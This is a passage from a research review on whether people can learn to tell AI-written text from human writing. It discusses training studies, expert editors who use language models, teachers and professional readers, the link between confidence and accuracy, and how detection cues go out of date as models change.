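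In this case, d′ did rise, from 0.01 without hints to 0.71 with the HD-RL hints, while c barely changed, from +0.12 to +0.08. With the hints, people caught more AI texts (a hit rate of 60.8%, compared with 45.4% without them) and wrongly suspected fewer human ones (a false-alarm rate of 33.3%, compared with 45.0%).

However, they may have learned very little about AI text. Suppose an AI-written post says that its author is "pumped but pretty nervous too" about a new job. A hint to look for neatly balanced emotional contrasts would make the post sound like AI, while a hint to look for informal, emotional language would make it sound human. Shu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify the hints by whether they suggested AI or a human. For AI-written posts, 81.4% of the HD-RL hints suggested AI, compared with under 40% for every other type of hint.

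A reader could therefore do well just by noticing what sort of author the hints seemed to describe. The hints may have revealed the LLM's verdict without stating it. That is still useful to someone who has the software, but people saw the hints while judging, so their 63.8% measures how well they did with help, not whether they gained a skill they could use without it. A test of learning would have to remove the hints and give the same people new texts.

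A similar doubt applies to detectors that provide explanations. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) presents a detector that marks suspicious passages and explains what is odd about each one. In one example, a text states that a system uses two servers, then describes one of them as both the server and the client. The detector points out the contradiction so that the user can check it.

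The detector separates human from AI text fairly well, with an AUC of 0.927, equivalent to a d′ of about 2.1. Creo and Ranganath suggest that it could also teach people to recognise AI text unaided. They compared its explanations with human annotations on qualities such as concreteness and plausibility, and the detector's explanations won 72.3% of the time on average. That is encouraging, but the comparison did not test whether anyone learns from the explanations. In Shu and colleagues' trial, explanations that people liked did not help.

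### Whether the gains last

Most of the evidence for learning comes from tests given during or just after a lesson. Clark and colleagues tested people immediately after the lesson, and Milička and colleagues measured improvement within a single session. Neither team retested the same readers days or weeks later. People could forget what they had learned, or go back to their old ideas once nobody was correcting them, though a short reminder might be enough to bring the skill back.

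The evidence on new genres is slightly better. The Czech readers improved on passages they hadn't seen, drawn at random from many kinds of writing, so they can't simply have memorised answers or learned the habits of one genre. But they saw this variety throughout the session, so we don't know how someone who practises on one genre would do on another. Clark and colleagues didn't test this either, because their practice examples came from the same genre as the test.

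Neither team tested whether people who had learned from one LLM's writing could recognise another's. The lessons used texts that an LLM had written or continued, not human texts that it had edited, so the results don't show whether training helps people spot an essay that an LLM has polished.

A good trial of a written guide could be fairly small. It could randomly assign half its readers to read Wikipedia's list and the other half to read an equally long text about something else, then have everyone judge an even mix of human and AI texts. Suppose the guide raised d′ from 0.35 to 0.60, which would take unbiased readers from 57% to 62% correct. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement, the trial would need about 1,600 judgments in each group, or 40 people judging 40 texts each. Because people differ in ability, 80 people in each group would be safer. The same people could judge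 texts from another genre and another LLM a month later, without the guide.

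## Experience with language models compared with professional expertise

Czech readers given feedback reached a d′ of about 0.9 by the end of a session, about as good as any training result described so far. The five frequent LLM users in Russell and colleagues' study reached 3.29 without training. This difference doesn't show that people learn much more from writing with LLMs than from feedback on 17 pairs of texts, because the five weren't assigned to write with LLMs, and the way the team found them makes it hard to tell how much their experience contributed.

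### Nine readers and sixty articles

Russell and colleagues hired their readers on the freelancing website Upwork. The articles averaged about 640 words and appeared without headlines, since each AI article shared its headline with a human one. For each article, the readers highlighted the passages that had influenced them and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice. They earned $2 an article and had a week to finish.

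The study began with five participants. One, who edited LLM-generated text every day, correctly identified whether 58 of the 60 articles were AI-generated. The other four, the nonexperts, were about as accurate as guessing.

Three of those four worked with text. One was a writer, another was an English tutor, copywriter and author, and the third did transcription and editing. None of the three had used an LLM more than a few times. The remaining nonexpert worked in finance and operations and used LLMs every day, but not for writing. This suggests that neither working with text nor using LLMs daily is enough by itself, although one daily user is very little evidence.

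The same five nonexperts did much better on short stories. They judged 60, half from a Reddit forum and half by an LLM, and caught 62.5% of the AI stories. The paper's table also lists an average "FPR" (false-alarm rate) of 78%, which would mean that they flagged more human stories than AI ones. This is probably a labelling mistake, because Russell and colleagues write that the nonexperts did better on stories than on articles, and the 78% makes sense as the share of human stories they recognised. Their d′ would then be about 1.1. The Reddit writers used "u" for "you" and put words in capitals, which the LLM had no instructions to imitate, so the nonexperts could evidently use a difference when it was obvious enough.

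Some of the nonexperts' ideas about the articles were the reverse of the truth. For example, they thought that people write more grammatically than LLMs. The experts (the accurate reader from the first group and four who joined later) knew that LLMs write more grammatically. Across all five rounds of the study, 53% of the experts' explanations mentioned vocabulary, 36% sentence structure, 25% grammar or punctuation, 24% originality and 22% quotations.

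Each expert had favourite cues. Annotators 2 and 3 paid attention to correct grammar and to lists of three examples. Annotator 4 considered how specific an article's details were and why it was written, while Annotator 5 checked whether the quotations sounded natural. Only Annotator 1 noticed the recurring names. A person named Emily or Sarah appeared in 19 of GPT-4o's 30 articles, usually as a quoted expert.

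Readers can only learn that GPT-4o often names its experts Emily by seeing examples. They could have noticed this during the experiment, since the names Emily and Sarah recurred across 19 articles. One reader joked in an explanation that Dr. Emily Carter "by now has more than a lifetime's worth of qualifications". So readers can learn something from a large batch of texts even without feedback, if the LLM repeats itself in a way that separate human authors wouldn't.

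### How the team found its experts

An appendix to the paper by Russell and colleagues describes a more selective recruitment process than the main text suggests. In the main text, they write that they recruited four more people with backgrounds like that of the accurate reader, and that all four did similarly well. This sounds as if they predicted that editors who used LLMs would be excellent, hired four, and were right about all of them.

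The team recruited ten people who had edited LLM output, used LLMs frequently and had a professional background in editing or writing. Each took a test of five articles, chosen because at least three of the original five readers had got them wrong. Five of the ten were right about at least four and went on to the rest of the 60 articles. Four of those five reached the required score of 90%.

The team left out anyone who scored below 90%, which partly guaranteed the experts' high average in this round. Annotator 3, who later had a lot of trouble with o1-Pro's articles, qualified with 54 out of 60, exactly 90%.

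The experts' ability was still real. Someone guessing would get 54 out of 60 right less than once in ten billion attempts, and the group's majority vote remained almost perfect on new articles in later rounds. The screening also suited the team's aim of finding the upper limit of human performance.

The evidence for a difference between people who write with LLMs and people who don't is much weaker than the gap between 92.7% and 56.7% makes it look. Fifteen people took part in the recruitment or the first test. Of the 11 who had experience of editing LLM text, 5 qualified as experts, and none of the other 4 did. If this experience made no difference and 5 of the 15 just happened to have the skill, all four people without the experience would still lack the skill about 15% of the time. The real share of experts among the LLM editors may be higher than 5 in 11, since those who failed the short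 test never tried the full set.

The short test provides a little more evidence. If ten people guessed, about two would pass on average, and five or more would pass only about 3% of the time. As a group, people who edit LLM text for a living therefore probably do better than guessing, even before anyone selects the best of them. But half of those tested failed, so this experience evidently doesn't make everyone an expert.

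### Language-model researchers in nine languages

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tested 19 students and postdoctoral researchers who worked on language technology, all judging texts in their native languages. The texts came from 16 collections in nine languages, with AI versions by 11 LLMs. The readers were right 87.6% of the time on average, or about 85% when each collection is weighted by its number of texts.

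The readers' accuracy varied widely across the 21 tests. They were right at least 97% of the time in 11 tests, but close to 50% of the time in two. The table shows some examples.

| Texts | Readers | Format | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| English summaries of peer reviews | 1 | Pairs | 99.8% |
| Chinese answers from a question site | 5 | Pairs | 99.6% |
| Arabic newspaper articles | 1 | Pairs | 92.7% |
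| Hindi news | 1 | Pairs | 85.2% |
| Russian academic summaries | 1 | Single texts | 80.0% |
| Kazakh Wikipedia | 2 | Pairs | 79.7% |
| Vietnamese Wikipedia | 1 | Pairs | 50.7% |
| Arabic dialect tweets | 1 | Single texts | 50.1% |

Many of the tests had only one reader, so it's hard to tell whether a score reflects the reader, the language or the type of text. Where several people judged the same Chinese texts, they all scored between 99% and 100% on answers by GPT-4o, and between 96% and 99% on student essays. These similar scores suggest that differences between the texts caused most of the variation in results. Wikipedia articles and tweets were difficult, while news, essays and reviews were mostly easier.

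The result for tweets is slightly better than it looks. Two thirds of the tweets were by AI, so answering "AI" every time would have given 67% accuracy. On average across the four dialects, the reader flagged about 43% of the AI tweets and 36% of the human ones as AI (d′ = 0.18, c = +0.27). That is still very little ability for someone who studies language models, and no better than untrained readers manage on ordinary prose.

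Most of the tests used pairs of texts, which also makes the overall figure higher than it would be on single texts. In a forced choice, 87.6% corresponds to a d′ of 1.63, and an unbiased reader with that d′ would be right about 79% of the time on single texts. This is far above the 54–60% estimated for ordinary readers, but well below the accuracy of Russell and colleagues' experts.

Some of the AI texts could also be recognised almost at a glance, for reasons that had little to do with their prose. Wang and colleagues found that the AI texts often contained bullet points and the asterisks and hash signs that chatbots use for formatting, while many human texts had become plain blocks of text, perhaps when someone collected and converted them. AI texts in languages other than English sometimes included stray English, and some Japanese ones contained bits of Chinese or Korean. However, someone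 who pastes a chatbot's answer into an essay can remove the formatting marks first.

Human texts also differed in more meaningful ways. They gave more exact names, dates and places, varied more in length and mood, and contained cultural and religious details that the AI versions lacked. The readers helped write new prompts telling the LLMs to be more specific and less formulaic, then judged the new texts in the same way. Average accuracy fell to 72.5%, a d′ of about 0.85 if we treat all the tests as pairs. Having worked on the prompts, these readers knew what the LLMs had been told to do better than other readers would.

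The study had no comparison group of ordinary readers, so it can't show how much the researchers' experience helped. Their experience also went beyond ordinary use of LLMs. The undergraduates among them had spent one or two years researching AI text detection, where they had probably seen many correctly labelled texts. In about half of the tests, the readers also saw labelled examples just beforehand. Their skill could therefore come from something like feedback rather than from using chatbots.

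Guo and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Wang and colleagues, compared eight people who often used LLMs with nine who didn't. The frequent users averaged over 90% accuracy, while the others were right 48% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese. ChatGPT was very new at the time, so if experience explains the gap, people must be able to learn quickly. In another early test, six researchers who often used LLMs had accuracies ranging from 41% to 94% on Reddit answers. Their results varied so much despite their similar experience that experience can't be the whole explanation.

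### Frequent use alone

Larger studies have asked ordinary people how often they use AI and checked whether the frequent users do better. Mostly they don't.

In Milička and colleagues' study, how often participants used language models, reported on an eight-point scale from "never" to "every day", didn't predict their accuracy. In the group without feedback, each step up the scale was associated with an increase of only 0.017 in the log-odds of a right answer (95% confidence interval −0.105 to 0.139).

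There are seven steps between "never" and "every day", so over the whole scale the interval allows a difference of roughly 20 percentage points in either direction. The study therefore doesn't rule out a useful benefit from frequent use, but it makes a benefit as large as the gap in Russell and colleagues' study unlikely, at least for short passages. In that study, the nonexperts' d′ would correspond to 53% correct on pairs of texts, and the experts' to 99%.

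By contrast, among people who received feedback, those who preferred to avoid AI for writing that mattered to them did slightly better. But Milička and colleagues tested nine such attitudes, and at least one link this strong would appear by chance in nearly a fifth of sets of nine tests.

Chein and colleagues' study found no reliable link between phone use and d′, which is even weaker evidence. The participants judged ChatGPT's texts no later than the spring of 2024, when even constant phone users had had less than 18 months to get used to its prose.

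In Zhao and colleagues' study, frequent chatbot users did better than others only at finding GPT-5's answer. They had no advantage on the other GPT-5 task or on either task with GPT-4. Experience may not have mattered with GPT-4 because anyone could see that its answers were longer. The difference between the two GPT-5 tasks is harder to explain. Perhaps people who know how a chatbot writes only think to use that knowledge when asked to look for a chatbot.

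### Learning, selection or the kind of use

The five experts could have been so accurate because they had learned from their work, because they were unusually able, or because they used LLMs differently from most frequent users. All three explanations are probably partly right.

The best evidence for learning is that the experts knew particular facts, such as which words LLMs overuse, that they couldn't have got from general intelligence. People who write with an LLM also know where each sentence came from, so they effectively see labelled examples all day. According to *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, an earlier study found a similar difference among journal editors. Experienced editorial board members struggled to tell AI papers from human ones, but those who had used LLMs did better.

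**Selection** clearly had some effect, since the team chose its experts by their scores. Ability also varies a lot among people with no special experience. In Chein and colleagues' study, the most accurate tenth of participants were right more than 70% of the time, compared with an average of 57%. The strongest predictor of accuracy was fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, measured with nine visual puzzles. Empathy made no difference, and attention and self-control made little.

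But fluid intelligence had too small an effect to explain how well Russell and colleagues' experts performed. Solving all nine puzzles rather than none predicted a d′ only 0.81 higher. The average participant had a d′ of 0.40 and solved 62% of the puzzles, so a perfect score predicts a d′ of about 0.7. The texts were only about 50 words long, and differences between people might be larger on whole articles. Still, it would be surprising if four in ten ordinary readers could score 90% on articles when only about one in ten scored over 70% on these short texts.

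Temple University (2025) reports that Chein's team there is now studying whether people can be encouraged to look for the right information or use a better strategy. If they can, some of the advantage of more intelligent readers may be teachable.

Selection could also have happened before the study began. Freelancers who are good at noticing AI prose are probably also good at removing it, so clients may be more likely to hire them for that work again. People who see nothing wrong with a chatbot's draft have less reason to become editors of such drafts. The skill would then have led to the experience, not the other way round. Such selection wouldn't explain how the experts learned the specific words, but it could explain why they learned them when others with similar jobs didn't.

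How people use LLMs could reconcile the experts' results with the weak findings about frequency of use. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has no reason to care about its wording, while someone editing an AI draft has to decide which words to keep and may delete the same ones repeatedly. Asking only how often people use LLMs puts both in the same category. The nonexpert who used LLMs daily for other purposes fits this explanation, but all the experts also edited, wrote or taught languages for a living, and they might have noticed the same things just by reading enough AI drafts.

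Most likely, people can learn to recognise AI prose by working closely on it, but some learn much more than others. On this account, Russell and colleagues' experts learned what they knew through such work, and their average is so high because of selection. The evidence for learning is much weaker than it could be, because nobody has tested the same people before and after they began writing with LLMs.

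### Teachers, lecturers and reviewers

Many people who read other people's writing for work have to decide whether it is AI-generated. They have far more practice at judging essays, applications or papers than the general public, but this seems to help them only a little.

Waltzer and colleagues (2023) gave high school teachers and students pairs of essays, one by a student and one by AI. Teachers picked correctly 70% of the time (d′ = 0.74) and students 62% of the time (d′ = 0.43). Chein and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that people in both groups who rated their own knowledge of the subject more highly did no better. They also cite a study in which college faculty did no better than their students.

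Fleckenstein and colleagues (2024) tested 89 novice and 200 experienced teachers on essays in English as a foreign language, some by students and some by AI. The novices couldn't tell the two kinds apart. The experienced teachers did slightly better, but only on high-quality essays. Milička and colleagues report the plausible explanation that experienced teachers know what good AI essays look like but don't realise that an LLM can also write a bad one on request. A student who asks for a mediocre essay might therefore attract less suspicion than one who asks for an excellent one.

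The results for professional readers in Ramos's review are mostly similar. The table gives those with clear figures for text.

| Readers | Number | Texts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| University lecturers | 63 | Excerpts of academic writing in German | 57% of AI texts, 64% of human texts |
| Oral and maxillofacial surgeons | 20 | Full research manuscripts | 54% |
| Medical school admissions readers | 17 | Personal statements | 56% |
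| Raters for a physical therapy programme | 2 | Personal statements | 97% and 99% |

Fiedler and Döpke, who tested the lecturers, also ran automatic detectors on the same excerpts. Like the lecturers, the detectors did only slightly better than chance, so either the excerpts were hard to classify or the detectors were poor.

Several other groups in the review did no better. Eight spine surgeons couldn't tell human-written from AI-written application statements for advanced training. Eight experienced peer reviewers had difficulty telling human from AI research abstracts on shoulder and elbow surgery, their own specialty. Forty-five psychologists and psychotherapists couldn't tell expert from AI answers to readers' questions about mental health. Most of these groups were so small that the studies could easily have missed a modest ability, but they would probably have detected one like that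 of Russell and colleagues' experts.

The two physical therapy raters are the exception. They also agreed with each other very closely, with a kappa of 0.92. If half of the statements were by AI and the two raters made their mistakes independently, accuracies of 97% and 99% would lead to agreement on

0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01 = 96.1%

of the statements, which is a kappa of 0.92. So the close agreement is just what two accurate people would produce, and gives no sign that they shared any mistaken ideas about AI text.

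It's not clear why the two physical therapy raters did so much better than the 17 medical school readers, who also judged personal statements. If neither group leaned toward one answer, the physical therapy raters had a d′ of about 4 and the medical school readers about 0.3. The two raters may have had useful experience with LLMs, or the AI statements in their study may have been unusually uniform. Reading applications for work can't explain the difference, since both groups did that.

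### Knowing a subject and knowing AI prose

A surgeon can tell whether a paper describes an operation correctly. That would reveal AI authorship if LLMs often got operations wrong and surgeons didn't, but either could write a correct description. Current AI prose is distinctive mostly for its habits of style, which have little to do with surgery.

*Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* found that experts in medicine and in the humanities could both identify ChatGPT's essays on medical topics. Both groups relied heavily on language and style, whether or not they were familiar with the content.

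Probability theory makes the difference clearer. When a reader notices a cue, the odds that the text is by AI should change according to Bayes' rule:

odds after the cue = odds before × P(cue | AI) / P(cue | human)

To judge how strongly a cue suggests AI, a reader needs to know how often it appears in AI texts, P(cue | AI), and in human texts, P(cue | human), or at least the ratio of the two. In Russell and colleagues' study, 63% of GPT-4o's articles included the name Emily or Sarah. Suppose that 3% of similar human articles also do. Finding either name then multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 21, so if half of the articles are by AI, an article with either name has a 95% chance of being AI-generated.

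A magazine editor might have a good sense of the 3% but no idea of the 63%, and would then pass over Dr. Emily Carter as one more scientist with a common name. Someone who chats with LLMs all day and rarely reads magazines may recognise the name from many chatbot answers, but can't be sure whether human journalists quote an Emily just as often.

Russell and colleagues' experts could know both numbers because they worked with prose and with LLMs. Of the nonexperts, three worked with prose and one used LLMs every day. Needing to know both numbers would explain why neither kind of experience was enough on its own, but with so few people this is only a hypothesis.

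It would also explain why familiarity with a type of writing sometimes helps a little. Chein and colleagues' participants, who had no special training in science, had a d′ of 0.54 on general news and 0.21 on science news. In another study they cite, people with more experience of haiku were better at telling human from AI haiku. Readers who know what people normally write in a genre can notice when something is missing, even if they know little about LLMs. But the difference between the two kinds of news could have another cause, such as science headlines being more formulaic whoever writes them.

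Professional expertise can also mislead readers who take quality as a sign of a human author. Ramos notes that evaluators often thought AI-written statements and manuscripts were better than the human ones. Wang and colleagues found that ten people preferred the human text only about half the time overall. Where these people had trouble telling the two apart, they preferred the AI text in at least two thirds of cases. An admissions reader who has spent years learning to reward clear, well-organised statements is good at finding them, but LLMs can write them too.

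### A study to separate learning from selection

The simplest improvement would be to repeat Russell and colleagues' first experiment without the screening. The team could recruit some editors who regularly work on LLM drafts and others who work only on human drafts, and have everyone judge all 60 articles. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second can score at least 90%, about 32 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

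This would show whether people who edit AI text are better at recognising it, but not why. People who were already good at recognising it might have chosen that work, or clients might have chosen them for it. To find out whether people learn the skill by doing the editing work, researchers would need to assign that work at random.

Researchers could recruit people who rarely write with LLMs and test them on equal numbers of human and AI texts. For the next two months, one group would write and edit with an LLM for a few hours a week. Another would spend the same time asking it questions, and a control group would edit drafts written by people. Nobody would receive lessons on AI text or feedback on their judgments. Everyone would then judge new texts, including some by a different LLM.

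If working on AI prose teaches people to recognise it, the group that wrote and edited with the LLM should improve most. If any regular contact is enough, the group that asked questions should improve as much. Improvement in every group, including the control group, would suggest that people had got better at the test or at reading closely. If nobody improved, and the best readers at the start were still the best at the end, selection would probably be the main reason for Russell and colleagues' result. Two months might also be too short to produce an improvement, since their experts may have had years of practice.

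With 60 texts before and 60 after, a study with about 65 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 between two groups' average gains in d′. This assumes that people's true gains have a standard deviation of 0.4. The researchers should also measure fluid intelligence at the start, to see whether more intelligent people learn faster.

The hardest part might be finding participants who haven't used LLMs, because so many people already have. One solution would be to train an LLM to have new habits, such as often using certain unusual verbs and naming experts Margaret. Nobody could have learned to recognise these habits before the study, however able or experienced they were. If the people who had edited this model's drafts could later pick out its texts and the others couldn't, they must have learned how from the editing.

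## Confidence and accuracy

When people judge whether a text is AI-generated, their confidence is usually only weakly related to their accuracy. In one experiment, they were least accurate when they felt most certain. A teacher who is right about 60% of essays could still be useful if she acted only on the judgments she was sure of, but this only works if she is more often right when she is sure.

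### What "overconfident" can mean

Average overconfidence is a reader's mean confidence minus their accuracy over all the texts. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of correct answers, so a well-calibrated reader correctly judges about 80% of the texts for which they say they are 80% sure. Metacognitive sensitivity is how much more confident a reader is when right than when wrong. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), a study of how well people remember what they made with AI, measures it as confidence in correct answers minus confidence in incorrect ones.

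Suppose Ada and Ben each judge 100 texts and get 60 right. Both say they are 80% sure about 50 of the texts and 60% sure about the other 50.

| Reader | Right when "80% sure" | Right when "60% sure" | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 35 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 71.7% | 67.5% |
| Ben | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 70% | 70% |

Ada and Ben are both 70% sure on average but get 60% right, so both are overconfident by ten points. Their calibration is about equally poor, since Ada is off by ten points at both confidence levels, while Ben is off by twenty when he says "80% sure" and by zero when he says "60% sure". But if we keep only the "80% sure" answers, Ada's accuracy rises to 70% while Ben's stays at 60%. A reader who said "60% sure" about every text and got 60% right would be perfectly calibrated, but we couldn't use their confidence to pick out the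 better answers.

Readers who are good at telling AI text from human text can more easily know when they are right, because they have stronger evidence. To allow for this, psychologists use meta-d′, which *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) defines as the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed link between confidence and correctness. Dividing meta-d′ by the reader's actual d′ gives the M-ratio. A value of 1 means confidence is as informative as it should be for someone of that ability, and a lower value means some information is lost. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out that, in principle, a general habit of giving high or low confidence ratings doesn't affect meta-d′. Studies of AI text mostly report averages and correlations instead, which are harder to interpret.

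### Sure and wrong

Milička and colleagues asked their Czech readers to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7. Feedback made the readers about ten percentage points more accurate but no more confident. Their average confidence rating was 4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without it.

Without feedback, people were right less often when they were more confident. Each step up the confidence scale multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.87. If the group's average accuracy of 55.4% applies at its average confidence, accuracy would be about 66% at the bottom of the scale and 46% at the top. Actual accuracy at the top, level 7, was also below 50%.

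With feedback, this reversal disappeared. Each step multiplied the odds by 1.09, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.086). The preprint's conclusion that these people were confident "primarily when their judgments are indeed correct" is therefore a bit too strong. In the published version, *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, the groups differ most at confidence level 7, where those with feedback did much better. The difference between the slopes is about 3.2 times its standard error, so feedback almost certainly changed how confidence related to accuracy. We still can't be sure it made confidence informative.

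The reversal probably arose because people felt sure when a passage matched their idea of human or AI writing. If that idea is wrong, the passages that match it best produce the most confidence and the most mistakes. The belief that humans write the more readable passage may have contributed, but the statistical model adjusts for which passage each person found easier to read, though not for how much easier. In both groups, people answered faster when they were more confident, which fits the explanation that an answer felt right because it came easily.

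Differences between readers might also explain part of the reversal. If the few readers who were wrong most of the time also gave high confidence ratings throughout, the slope could be negative even if no individual reader was more confident when wrong than when right.

Zhao and colleagues' readers could describe fairly well what had guided their choices about GPT-4's answers. But someone can know that they look for warmth or good grammar and still be wrong about what those cues indicate.

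In Russell and colleagues' study, the nonexperts' confidence averaged 4.03 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.39 for the experts. To compare these ratings with accuracy, we can assume that 1 means 50% sure, 5 means 100% sure and the steps are equal. On that assumption, the nonexperts felt about 88% sure and were right 52% of the time, while the experts felt about 92% sure and were right 95% of the time. Because the two groups were almost equally confident, asking people how sure they were would have been a poor way to find the experts.

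The experts were slightly less confident when the articles were harder to identify. Their confidence averaged between 4.38 and 4.48 in the first three rounds and fell to 4.21 for o1-Pro's articles. That is a small drop considering that Annotator 3 missed 25 of the 30 AI articles in that round, although we can't tell from a five-person average whether Annotator 3 became less confident.

### Teachers and other readers

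Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found in *Do teachers spot AI?* that experienced teachers, like novices, were overconfident about their judgments of student essays.

In *Can you spot the bot?* (Waltzer, Pilegard and Heyman, 2024), by contrast, college instructors and students underestimated their ability. Each person judged six pairs of short psychology essays, with one essay in each pair written by a student and the other by ChatGPT. Beforehand, they rated their confidence at 35 out of 100 on average. The instructors were right 70% of the time and the students 60%, but afterwards they underestimated their scores by about 15 percentage points. They thought they had got roughly half right, which is the score expected from guessing.

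The study took place in the spring of 2023, when half the students and over a third of the instructors had never used ChatGPT, so their modesty was reasonable. Perhaps people become overconfident once they have seen enough AI text to form a theory about it, but these two studies differ in too many ways to show that.

Confidence before the test didn't predict accuracy, either in this study or in an earlier one with high school teachers and students, *Testing the Ability of Teachers and Students to Differentiate between Essays* (Waltzer, Cox and colleagues, 2023). Estimates made after the test weren't much better. They correlated weakly with the college instructors' actual scores (0.20) and had no reliable link to those of the college students or the high school participants.

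We shouldn't read too much into this, because six pairs are a very short test. Someone with a true accuracy of 65% could easily get anything from two to six right, so even a person with excellent self-knowledge would often predict the score badly. Confidence in each answer is a fairer measure of self-knowledge. It didn't predict accuracy in the high school study either, but it did slightly in the college study. Instructors there were right 73% of the time when their confidence was above the middle of the scale and 65% of the time otherwise. For students, the figures were 63% and 56%.

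In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), 288 people in the UK judged whether 50 Amazon reviews were written by a person or by AI. ChatGPT o1 wrote half of them, with instructions to include typing errors and slang. People were right 50.8% of the time, with an average confidence of 67 out of 100, and more confident people were no more accurate. That last result calls for similar caution, because people showed very little ability that confidence could predict. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and guessing alone would produce about 7.

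In that study, people's confidence also fell by about three points over the session, although nobody told them how they were doing. They may have realised the task was harder than they had expected. They needed a much larger correction, and becoming less confident in general didn't show them which answers were wrong.

People can also be more confident when judging AI text that fools them more often. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, 403 Japanese readers mistook a comment by GPT-o1 for human writing 59% of the time, compared with 44% for one by GPT-4o. Their odds of giving a higher confidence rating were also 40% greater for GPT-o1's comment. The study used only one comment from each model, so the difference may be due to those particular comments.

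Images give a more encouraging result. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people tried to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, and their accuracy rose from about 30% at confidence level 2 to 82% at level 7. So people can sometimes tell when they are right about AI content. Perhaps images differ from text here because an impossible hand or a garbled sign is rare in real photographs and hard to misinterpret, while a formal tone or a neat conclusion is also common in human writing.

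### Why everyday reading rarely corrects the error

People who can't recognise AI text may not realise it, because most people have never been tested on it and nothing obvious happens when they fail. Milička and colleagues contrast this with swimming, which people who have never learned generally know they can't do.

Someone who takes an AI-written post for a human one never finds out, so they don't remember it as a mistake. A reader who spots ten chatbot posts in a week and misses a hundred will remember the ten, and may conclude that AI text is easy to recognise when they have only noticed the examples that were easy for them.

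False accusations are more visible, but people don't reliably learn from them either. Suppose a teacher reads essays from 100 students, 20 of them written by AI. She is cautious and accuses 5 of the students who used AI and 12 of the 80 who didn't, which is a d′ of about 0.36. Three of the five who used AI admit it, but the other two deny it, as do all twelve who wrote their own essays.

The teacher accused 17 students of using AI. Three confessed and 14 denied it. Twelve of the denials are true, but she can't tell which, because a student who cheated might also deny it. If she counts only the confessions, she was right three times out of three. In fact, she was right about 5 of the 17 students and missed 15 other AI essays.

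Teachers can rely on a wrong cue for years. In UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers*, the psychologist Gail Heyman says that many teachers in the high school study guessed that ChatGPT had written the better essay. A teacher who takes good writing as a sign of ChatGPT will sometimes accuse her best writers, and their denials will sound to her like a cheat's.

Someone who honestly denies using AI can be wrong. *The AI Memory Gap* found that people sometimes misremembered the source of what they had produced with or without AI. Their confidence about where an idea came from averaged 78.9 when they had used AI for both the idea and its elaboration, not far below the 85.2 when they had used it for neither. But this is no reason to assume that a student who denies using AI has forgotten.

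The same difficulty affects researchers who study accusations outside the laboratory. Amazon customers who complain that a book is AI-generated may have recognised AI writing or may be wrong, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* leaves open which. We therefore can't measure how well people spot AI-generated books by counting such complaints.

One partial remedy is for readers to write down a judgment and their confidence in it before checking the text with a good automatic detector. This would give them something close to the feedback that helped the Czech readers, including on texts they hadn't suspected of being AI-generated. They would also learn to make the detector's mistakes, so the method would work best on the kinds of text the detector handles well.

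### Choosing which judgments to act on

Readers who are poor at recognising AI text would be unreliable even if they knew as well as possible when they were likely to be right. The table shows how accurate readers would be if they acted only on the judgments they were most confident in. It assumes that half of the texts are AI-generated, that readers don't lean toward either answer, and that their M-ratio is 1.

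| Sensitivity (d′) | All judgments | Surest half | Surest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, an ordinary reader | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| 0.9, the Czech readers' estimated level after feedback | 67% | 77% | 88% |
| 3.3, Russell and colleagues' experts | 95% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An ordinary reader who acted only on the one judgment in ten they were most confident about would still be wrong a third of the time. Someone with a d′ of 0.9 could gain a lot of accuracy by being this selective, but only if their confidence reflected the evidence, and the results from the Czech readers don't establish that it did. The experts hardly need to be selective, except where a single mistake would have serious consequences.

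Real readers seem to fall well short of these figures. For people who are right on 70% of pairs, like the college instructors, the surer answers would be about 20 percentage points more accurate than the rest if confidence were ideal. The actual gap was 8 points. Keeping only the answers that the instructors felt surer about would have raised accuracy from 70% to 73%, but would have discarded three or four answers in ten. For the Czech readers without feedback, the same rule would have kept their least accurate answers.

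An LLM's stated confidence also needs checking against its accuracy. When Waltzer and colleagues gave their college test to ChatGPT in 2023, its confidence ratings averaged 90 out of 100, but only 63% of its answers were right. Desai and colleagues had newer LLMs name the particular person who wrote a text, which is harder than telling AI from human. The Claude models' stated confidence was too low, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's averaged 43% and its accuracy was 5%.

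A short test with known answers is a much better way to choose human readers than asking how sure they are. Suppose the test has 20 texts, half of them AI, and the pass mark is 16. A reader with 95% accuracy would pass more than 99% of the time, an ordinary reader with 57% accuracy about 3% of the time, and someone guessing less than 1% of the time. If readers also rated their confidence in each answer as a percentage, a longer test could show which of them are right more often when they are more confident. The texts would need to resemble those the readers will later judge, because Annotator 3 would easily have passed a test that used GPT-4o's articles.

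## What happens when the models change

Annotator 3 recognised GPT-4o's articles well enough to qualify as an expert, then missed most of o1-Pro's. Anyone who learns to spot AI text runs this risk, because they learn the habits of particular models, and developers keep replacing those models.

### How a cue goes out of date

A cue works because it is more common in AI text than in human text, or the other way round. It can become less useful when a new model stops producing it, users prompt or edit it away, or people start writing that way themselves.

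Suppose a reader relies on two independent cues, words that LLMs overuse and uniform sentences. On its own, the vocabulary would give a d′ of 2 and the sentences a d′ of 1. The reader does best by weighting each cue in proportion to its d′, which gives

d′ = (2 × 2 + 1 × 1) / √(2² + 1²) = 2.24

The top of the fraction is the average difference between AI and human texts on the weighted score, and the bottom is the spread of that score. Now a new model comes out that uses these words only as often as people do. If the reader keeps the old weights,

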